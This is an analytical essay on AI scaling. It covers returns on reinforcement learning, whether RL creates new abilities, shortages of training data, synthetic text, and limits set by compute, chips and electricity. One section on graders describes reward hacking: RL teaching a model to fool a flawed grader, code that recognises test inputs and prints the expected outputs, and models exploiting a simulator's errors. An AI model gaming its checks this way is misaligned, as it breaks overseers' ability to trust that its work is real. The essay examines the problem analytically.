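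At first, this exchange rate favored developers because RL cost far less than pre-training. Using ten times more RL barely raised the training bill, and it cut the cost of an answer of a given quality to a third. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total training bill by 5.5. On Ord's numbers, the savings on answers would cover that increase only if the developer would otherwise have spent about seven times as much on running the model as on training it. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times more RL, before cheap scaling ended.

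Ord also estimates that matching a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This estimate is much more speculative because it combines his exchange rate with two older estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. One of the two comes from programs that play board games.

Epoch AI calls the evidence thin, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts that mostly lacked numbers. The version of the o1 chart in his later preprint has labels, which confirm the hundredfold range. Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms can make performance rise faster with RL compute. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, an earlier and widely used method, with each increase in compute. If a frontier developer achieved the same improvement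 over OpenAI's 2024 methods, the gap Ord found between RL and inference would disappear. Epoch AI concedes that those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently at the time, because it was such a small part of the budget. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made considerable progress since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. Much of their effort has also gone into new kinds of work, which a chart of AIME scores can't show.

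In *How well does RL scale* (2025), a LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter argues that he compares the two lines at the wrong point. According to the commenter, scores level off as reasoning gets longer, and RL raises the level they reach. If so, Grok 4 (a model from xAI) without its RL training could not match the finished model even if it reasoned for 100 times as long. Ord replies that users still have to pay for longer answers to get most of the benefit.

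Another commenter questions Ord's explanation for the poor returns. RL gives the model one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pre-training gives it a correct answer for every token. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same compute. The commenter points out that if this disadvantage were constant, RL would need more compute to reach any given level of performance, but its line would be just as steep. The line would be less steep only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

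Ord accepted the correction and suggested how this could happen. During the training of DeepSeek-R1, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. A possible remedy is to train models to keep their answers short. The commenter expects returns to improve as developers put more effort into new training problems and less into repeating old ones, and guesses that the disadvantage compared with pre-training is real but smaller than Ord thinks.

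I would not put much weight on the figure of 10,000.

Ord's estimate rests on one benchmark and one company's early methods, and both the cost of RL and the rate at which performance improves with RL compute have probably changed since. The direction of the estimate is more secure, because RL compute produced smaller gains than inference compute in every comparison Ord found. This evidence doesn't establish whether RL can give a model capabilities that longer reasoning alone could not.

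### New abilities or old ones

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is no use to most people, although in some sense it can solve it. Researchers measure this hidden ability with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

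Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5 per cent of its attempts, and after RL it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Pass@1 has then risen from 5 to 60 per cent, while pass@100 has fallen from over 99 to 60 per cent.

Yue and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that RL often improved pass@1 in real models, but given many attempts, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that RL has mostly shifted probability between solutions the base model could already produce. This is plausible because a problem with no successful attempts gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

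*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal version of this argument: if the base model cannot generate any correct answer to a problem, no algorithm of this type can make progress on it. The argument is correct but less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many attempts the developer can run.

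The best-known reply is ProRL, by Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. They spent about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and took several measures to keep training stable. They reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. If they are right, earlier studies may have stopped too soon, or used too narrow a set of tasks, to see new abilities.

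Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. They took 1,024 samples per problem from Qwen3-14B, before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16% to 33% | 90% to 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% to 24% | 77% to 83% |
| CodeContests (competition programming) | 20% to 26% | 63% to 64% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 37% to 46% | 100% to 97% |
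| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 4% to 10% | 34% to 51% |

Several of these numbers are less informative than they look. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the changes amount to two problems lost in one year and two gained in the next. Three of those four problems changed status because of one to three correct answers among 1,024. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model that guesses at random will eventually hit every answer. Guessing is a problem even for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because 1,024 random guesses per problem would find about 64 per cent of the answers. Cheng and colleagues note, citing other work, that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

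BoxNet offers stronger evidence that RL can add new abilities. In one puzzle, Google's Gemma 3 had to move three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. It failed all 1,024 times before RL and succeeded 749 times afterwards, although its RL training had used only mathematics problems. The base model may have had some chance of success, but that chance was very unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent. In practice, a rise from there to 73 per cent gives users a new ability. However, Gemma's pass@1 across BoxNet fell from 9 to 7 per cent, because it became less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve.

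Even a large rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL has taught a model a new way to reason. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability between existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. The change depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts, where a small shift can decide whether any attempt succeeds.

They also used a language model to sort 7,680 of Qwen's answers by strategy. After RL, Qwen used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But about 13 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. With more attempts, the base model would presumably have used some of those strategies too.

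*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the solutions lost during RL should mostly be to problems that the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a common but wrong approach before the model produces the rare correct one. On this account, the loss is a fault in the training method that developers could fix, though the paper's proposed fix only preserves existing solutions and does not find new ones.

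*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve during RL training. The model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, so the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) could fall. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. This suggests that developers can get more from RL by choosing harder problems, as long as the model still occasionally solves them.

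According to the survey on reward modelling, most researchers now think the outcome of RL depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. RL makes a model more reliable at tasks it can manage and may produce new behaviour on slightly harder ones. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, and it means Pachocki and the optimists about RL are each partly right. A better base model lets RL work on more problems, and solving those may make harder ones solvable too. How far this can continue is unknown. The published experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and most trained them on a single set of problems instead of progressively harder ones.

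### Problems, graders and time

Even if RL can keep extending what models can do, developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not reliably. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90 per cent of the time, and problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to training. As the model improves, fewer of the original problems are useful. More compute can't replace them, so developers have to find or build new ones.

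The variety of training problems seems to matter as well as the quantity. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems, for the same number of steps. The model trained on both scored 46 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 33 per cent for the model trained on mathematics alone. This is a single pair of runs, so the size of the difference may be partly luck, but the difference is larger than many changes to the algorithm produce.

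Skills learned through RL don't reliably transfer from one kind of work to another. After RL on mathematics, Qwen improved from 54 to 66 per cent on a planning test but fell from 31 to 23 per cent on a test of using software tools. In one case, it made the correct tool request but then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong. Gemma, trained on the same problems, got better at using tools and worse at planning. A developer that wants a model to be good at many jobs will probably have to build training environments for many of them.

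One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects this, and thinks RL could take up most of the compute budget even if it scales worse than pre-training. Some skills are hard to learn from existing text, so a developer may have to build an environment where the model can practise them.

Many valuable tasks also have no reliable automatic grader. For example, no program can check whether a legal argument would persuade a judge. Developers can instead use a reward model or have a language model grade the work against written criteria. Either way, RL pushes the model towards whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. Khatri and colleagues leave these graders and long, multi-step tasks to future research, so their curves are little help in predicting how RL will scale on such work.

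Flaws in a grader do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 50 per cent of its attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts another 2 per cent. About 4 per cent of the attempts that training reinforces are then wrong. If the model solves a harder type in only 1 per cent of its attempts and the grader still wrongly accepts 2 per cent, two thirds of the reinforced attempts are wrong. RL will then mostly teach the model to fool the grader on problems where it might otherwise have taught a new ability.

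A program can pass programming tests without solving the problem, because no set of tests covers everything. For example, it can recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. In the mixed run by Cheng and colleagues, the reward for code was the share of ten tests that a program passed. On one problem with up to 100,000 inputs, the base model had written correct programs in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training, none of its programs passed because all were too slow. The researchers think training shifted the model towards other strategies. Partial credit might have contributed, since a slow program can still pass the smaller tests, but they did not test that explanation.

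Time could also become a limit. The largest ScaleRL run took about 7,400 steps, which is practical when a model can finish a mathematics problem in minutes. If each attempt took a day, perhaps because the model had to wait for a laboratory result, 7,400 steps in sequence would take 20 years. ScaleRL lets the machines that generate attempts fall up to eight steps behind the machines that train on them, which would reduce the time to about two and a half years. Developers can simulate some slow work to speed it up, but the simulator then becomes part of the grader, and the model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

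## Whether training data will run out

Developers can run short of problems for RL and text for pre-training. According to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute they use for pre-training has been growing fourfold each year.

In the Chinchilla formula, part of the loss depends only on the number of training tokens, so a larger model can't reduce it. With the constants published in 2022, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens keeps a data penalty of about 0.036 however many parameters it has. Text and parameters therefore have to grow together. With *r* tokens per parameter and *C* FLOP of compute, a developer needs this many tokens:

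D = √(r × C / 6)

The usual value of *r* is 20, but developers use much higher values when they want a model that is cheap to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 600, following the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 600 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 100 trillion |
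| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 224 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 2,236 trillion |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the first row, if McCandlish's figure is right. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pre-training runs so far at roughly the second row.

### How much text people have written

The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will be using all of this text between 2026 and 2032. The median date is 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

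In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. They estimated the raw total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40 per cent of web text, once duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition, and the usable text comes to perhaps 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

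In 2022 the same group estimated that there were only 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to exhaust them by 2024. Over the next two years the estimate grew thirtyfold, mostly because existing text turned out to be more useful than expected. Other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and papers, and that developers could train models on the same text several times with little harm.

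The forecast also depends on how quickly training runs grow. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would be 100 times as large as today's largest. If developers fall well short of that and keep to the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the text will last longer. But training smaller models on more text uses it up sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that at five times the usual ratio, the text would run out in 2027. At DeepSeek V4's ratio, which is 30 times the usual one, a run the size of today's largest would already need most of the effective stock.

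Other sources of human data would delay the shortage only briefly. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of that text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Using it would also seriously breach people's privacy. Ten million people typing full time could add 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could also keep the amount of text fixed and enlarge only the model, which would give gains equivalent to increasing compute by up to a hundredfold before further enlargement stopped helping.

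### Reading the same text again

The best-known study of repetition is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), who first published it in 2023. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. They summarised the value of repetition in a formula:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

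*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant, which Lyu (2026) gives as about 15.4 in a set of lecture slides. With that value, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen are worth one pass over 10.6 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than one pass over 16.4 times as much.

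In this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models do get worse, because they start to memorise passages instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Kim and colleagues point out that the original team removed most of the runs in which this happened before fitting the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it, which in its simplest form is:

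penalty = P × R × N / U

*P* is a fitted constant and *N* is the number of parameters, so the harm grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to its text. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using three formulas to plan training runs with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula led to a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues led to 950 million parameters, seven passes and a perplexity of 19.3. A fuller version of the new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes, and the perplexity fell to 17.7. A developer with plenty of compute and little text should apparently spend more of that compute on a larger model.

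Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens. The standard approach of making more passes over the data and adding parameters got no lower than a loss of 3.75. They increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. This change lowered the estimated limit to 3.43, and averaging the predictions of an ensemble of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.17.

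The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure, which is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. To match the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much. To avoid the compute needed to run five models for every answer, they trained a single small model on the original text mixed with text from an eight-model ensemble. The small model kept 83 per cent of that ensemble's improvement.

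Other techniques add less once weight decay is strong. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained their models to predict the next token when random earlier tokens were hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, do about as well as ordinary models on repeated text when both have strong weight decay. In earlier reports that diffusion models get more out of repeated text, the ordinary models had too little weight decay.

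All these experiments used dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating data harms these models more. Among the smallest models tested, repetition clearly hurt the mixtures of experts at four passes through the data, but didn't hurt the dense models until about eight. By 32 passes, the mixtures of experts no longer had any advantage over the dense models. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, prevented much of the harm, but no method worked as well as training on fresh text.

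It is hard to say how many passes over its training data a frontier model could tolerate, because larger models overfit sooner but larger datasets may tolerate more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) bases the claim about datasets on a mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, with some evidence from language models. How developers spread the repetition also matters. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that repeating a medium-sized part of the dataset many times does more harm than repeating a large part a few times or a small part many times.

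Kim and colleagues also found these gains with a training setup far from current practice. Their largest models had about 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla ratio suggests. For a developer with 50 trillion unique tokens, that would mean 350 trillion parameters, and one pass over the data would take about 10^29 FLOP, or 200 times the compute of today's largest runs. For developers who do the opposite and train small models on hundreds of tokens per parameter, the safe limit is still about four passes, which Epoch AI's estimate of the data stock already counts.

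### How much of the web to keep

Plain text is only 5 to 10 per cent of the data in a typical web page, so developers first have to extract it from the surrounding code. They then discard most of that text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset, keeps about 2 per cent of the crawled text.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering the crawl improves models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from it, made five filtered versions, and trained models of various sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample. The smallest models did best when trained on filtered text. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version, provided they trained for long enough. With enough training, the larger models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. Apparently, large models have enough capacity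 to learn from poor text without it interfering with what they learn from good text, and small models do not.

The compute needed before using no filter becomes the best choice grows quickly with the size of the crawl. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would take around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times today's largest runs. For now, developers should keep filtering, though less strictly as their compute grows.

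Other evidence is mixed. Jha and colleagues got better results from fresh, unfiltered text than from strictly filtered text repeated 32 times. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training only on the best text did harm beyond about 10^21 FLOP, and that labelling documents by quality worked better than discarding the weaker ones. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating a small, information-rich selection beat randomly chosen fresh text, even well past four passes. These results probably disagree partly because the filters required different numbers of passes over the remaining text. Keeping only the best text is worthwhile until so little remains that the model has to read it dozens of times.

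### Text written by models

Models could easily generate enough text to make up the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produce 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. It is unclear whether another model can learn anything from that text.

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation of models trained on the previous one's output. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. A model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and neither could any later model in the chain.

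The usual reply is that developers would keep the original text. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Kim and colleagues used a model of 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first, and its loss was about as low as their estimate for an infinitely large single model trained on the original text alone.

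The student learned more than its teacher knew, probably because the teacher had not learned everything in the original text and the student combined the teacher's knowledge with what it learned for itself, much as an ensemble does. The experiment covered a single generation at a very small scale, so it doesn't show that a developer could repeat the process indefinitely. The process also can't supply facts missing from the original text.

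Developers also use models to rewrite existing documents, for example as questions and answers. A model trained on several wordings of the same fact is less likely to memorise one of them, so a rewritten copy may well be more useful than another pass over the original, though the rewriting model can introduce mistakes. K2-Horizon's developers found such text worth using, since they included roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, but this figure doesn't show how much human text it replaced.

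Output from a stronger model is the safest kind of synthetic text, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. It can temporarily create one by using more compute, for example by combining several models in an ensemble or by having a model reason at length and keeping the solutions that pass a check. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check and RL already works well. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic examples. A shortage of good text about history or law is harder to fix with synthetic data.

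### What better data has been worth so far

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment on how much of the progress in pre-training came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published way of building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consisted of text that a classifier had picked from the whole web as likely to improve a model.

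Patel and Han trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They also compared recipes and datasets at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and repeated those runs at least three times. They couldn't fairly compare losses, because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data. Instead, they estimated compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 recipe and dataset from the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

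| Improvement from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Model and training recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But if they were independent, their compute-equivalent gains should multiply to about 44-fold, and the measured gain from both together is only about 15-fold (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years). The two seem to overlap quite a lot when measured in compute, though data still contributes more of the gain.

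The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Training on the Pile gave worse scores than training on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is much larger and more varied. Patel and Han think this is because the Pile includes patents, medical papers and parliamentary debates, which are little help with simple questions in everyday English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a medical exam.

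The largest of these runs used a ten-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP that marks the frontier. At that scale, the experiment probably overstates the value of data selection, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of selected data shrank and then reversed as their models grew. The experiment probably also understates the value of work on models, because comparing small models doesn't measure how that work helps large ones. As Patel and Han say themselves, much of it made training large models possible at all, by preventing training from breaking down or reducing the memory it needs.

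Better data plausibly still matters a great deal for larger models, since today's frontier is well below the point at which Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stop helping. However, the ratio of about three to one between data and models should not be applied to these larger models. Patel and Han's experiment also covered only past gains from choosing among existing web pages, which get harder to repeat once developers have found the best pages. Synthetic text would then have to take over as the source of gains, and the experiment did not test it.

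### Quantity or usefulness

For general-purpose models, the usefulness of the remaining text looks like a tighter limit than its quantity for the next few years. Developers leave out most of the available crawl because repeating good text currently improves a model more than adding poor text. The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also fell steeply in 2026, when the amount of human text can hardly have changed. Ord is probably right that each additional batch of text is worse than the last, but larger models can make use of worse text. If so, each improvement will cost developers more long before they run out of web pages. Quantity matters sooner in specialised fields and smaller languages, where there may be too little text of any quality.

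Outsiders can't measure how much data scarcity limits frontier models, because most frontier developers don't publish even the size of their datasets. The total alone wouldn't be enough, since 30 trillion training tokens could be 30 trillion tokens of fresh human text, 5 trillion that the model read six times, or mostly text generated by an earlier model. Developers would also need to report how many unique human tokens they used, how often they repeated each source, and how much of the rest was synthetic.

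Researchers could train three otherwise identical models, adding fresh text to one, repeated text to another and synthetic text to the third, and test them all on text that people wrote after the training data was collected. This would show how many repeated or synthetic tokens it takes to replace one fresh token. If that number kept rising from one generation of models to the next, useful data would be running out, however much text was left on the web.

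## How far compute and training efficiency can still grow

A developer with enough good text still needs processors to train on it and an efficient training method. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so ten times the compute with a method three times as efficient gives the same result as thirty times the compute with the old method. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute. Since GPT-4, surprisingly little of the growth in the best models' effective compute has come from larger training runs.

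### The largest runs and the best models

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model released two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used 56 times GPT-4's compute. But most of the leading models up to September 2025, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Developers who stayed closer to the trend did not get the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

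Kaplan, like McCandlish, put most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, and IT之家 reports him adding that many used far less. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models used at most about five times its training compute, more than three years later. The largest Claude models may well be exceptions. It is also unclear what the figure counts. When a large model writes training data for a smaller one, a developer could reasonably count the large model's training compute toward the smaller one's total or leave it out.

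GPT-5 was the most visible break from the trend of rising training compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI thinks it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Early post-training took little compute, which explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller base model, but not why it didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 itself.

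Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to scale post-training on a larger model. RL takes longer on a larger model because the model has to generate every attempt, and a new method needs many experiments before a full run. Good training tasks also take time to design. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model because Anthropic's were consistently better at programming and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. It therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

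OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. A rough calculation supports him. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and large runs typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. Each chip would therefore perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, and the run would need about 320,000 chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44 per cent of its compute to answer users, which would have left only 280,000 chips for everything else.

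So OpenAI had good reasons for a smaller run even if pre-training still worked. But a company that expected a spectacular model from ten times the compute would probably have found the chips eventually. OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model, according to You. The shortage of chips and the disappointing returns probably reinforced each other.

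### Dividing compute between the stages

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the developer's problem as a trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference. Leave inference aside for a moment, and suppose that a model's capability is

a × ln P + b × ln R

where *P* is the compute for pre-training and *R* the compute for RL. Tripling either one adds a fixed amount, however large it already is. For any total budget, the best split is then P/R = a/b. If *a* and *b* are equal, each stage should get half.

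Under this formula, a developer that starts with 100 units of pre-training compute and one of RL should put nearly all new compute into RL until the two are equal, then increase both at the same rate. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, seems to have meant something similar when he wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns."

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) used the same logic to argue that RL compute could keep growing tenfold every few months for about a year. By then it would be a large part of the whole budget and could grow only as fast as the budget did. In September 2025, Epoch AI again warned that the growth of post-training couldn't last "for much more than a year."

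Growth in RL compute has almost certainly slowed since. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. A developer that spent $2 million on post-training in September 2024 and kept up that pace at constant prices would have been spending over $6 trillion by November 2026. Because a slowdown was inevitable, the forecast can only be tested on its timing, which can't be checked from public evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they split their compute. Their pre-training losses did fall steeply in 2026, as one would expect if pre-training had become a good investment again.

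*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applied the same reasoning to capabilities. It calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected them to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizeable share of compute. That slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. Progress can continue without slowing after RL compute stops outgrowing the budget, if developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute.

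### Money, chips and electricity

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, whereas Grok 4, one of the most expensive models of that time, cost around $500 million to train. Most of OpenAI's spending outside final training runs went on experiments. Developers could pay for a much larger final run by running fewer experiments, and the fact that they don't suggests that they value the experiments more.

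Revenue has kept up with the trend in training compute so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors have also been willing to pay in advance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes $500 billion of compute deals.

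Fivefold annual growth in training compute quickly becomes expensive. If a run costs $500 million in the first year, a run two years later would cost $12.5 billion, and one four years later over $300 billion, at a constant price per operation. Even if that price halved every two years, the run four years later would still cost nearly $80 billion. To justify spending that much, a company would need a very good reason to expect the model to earn the money back before a rival matched it with a cheaper one.

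Chips take time to make and install. To release a model with a hundred times the compute every two years, a developer would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible, he says, though capacity would still have to grow almost fivefold a year. In 2025, Transformer reported his estimate that no new training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Few individual data centres could handle such a run at the time, and spreading it over several makes it less efficient.

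Electricity also limits growth. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the server and cooling, so the 320,000 chips in the earlier calculation would need about 450 megawatts for three months. A three-month run of 10^28 FLOP on H100s would need 4.5 gigawatts, the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but not enough to keep pace with fivefold growth. In 2024, Epoch AI judged electricity and chip production to be the tightest limits, but still thought a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030.

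A training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use around 400 times the compute of the largest runs so far, if those are near 5 × 10^26 FLOP as Mohri and colleagues estimate. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase would remove a little under 60 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, if developers can find enough text. There is a lot of physical room for growth, but developers could make an increase this large only once. After 2030, the money and electricity available to AI companies could hardly keep growing fivefold a year, since the companies would soon need a large share of the whole economy's supply of both.

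### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Gains in training efficiency have no obvious physical limit, but published estimates of their pace range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

The best-known estimate is that training efficiency grows about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law with a time trend to the losses of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

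An analysis on LessWrong by Aaron Scher is at the other end of the range, with a title suggesting that "catch-up" progress might be 60 times a year. Scher asked how much less compute later models needed to match the benchmark scores of earlier ones. This measure includes everything that improves a score, such as RL, longer reasoning and distillation from stronger models, most of which don't show up in the loss. Followers also benefit from knowing that the result is possible and roughly how the leader got it.

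In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. That is nearly a sixfold speedup per year over about two years, though part of it comes from software that keeps the chips busier rather than from better learning.

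| Estimate | What has to stay constant | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Average score of small models on easy benchmarks | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard text | About 3 times |
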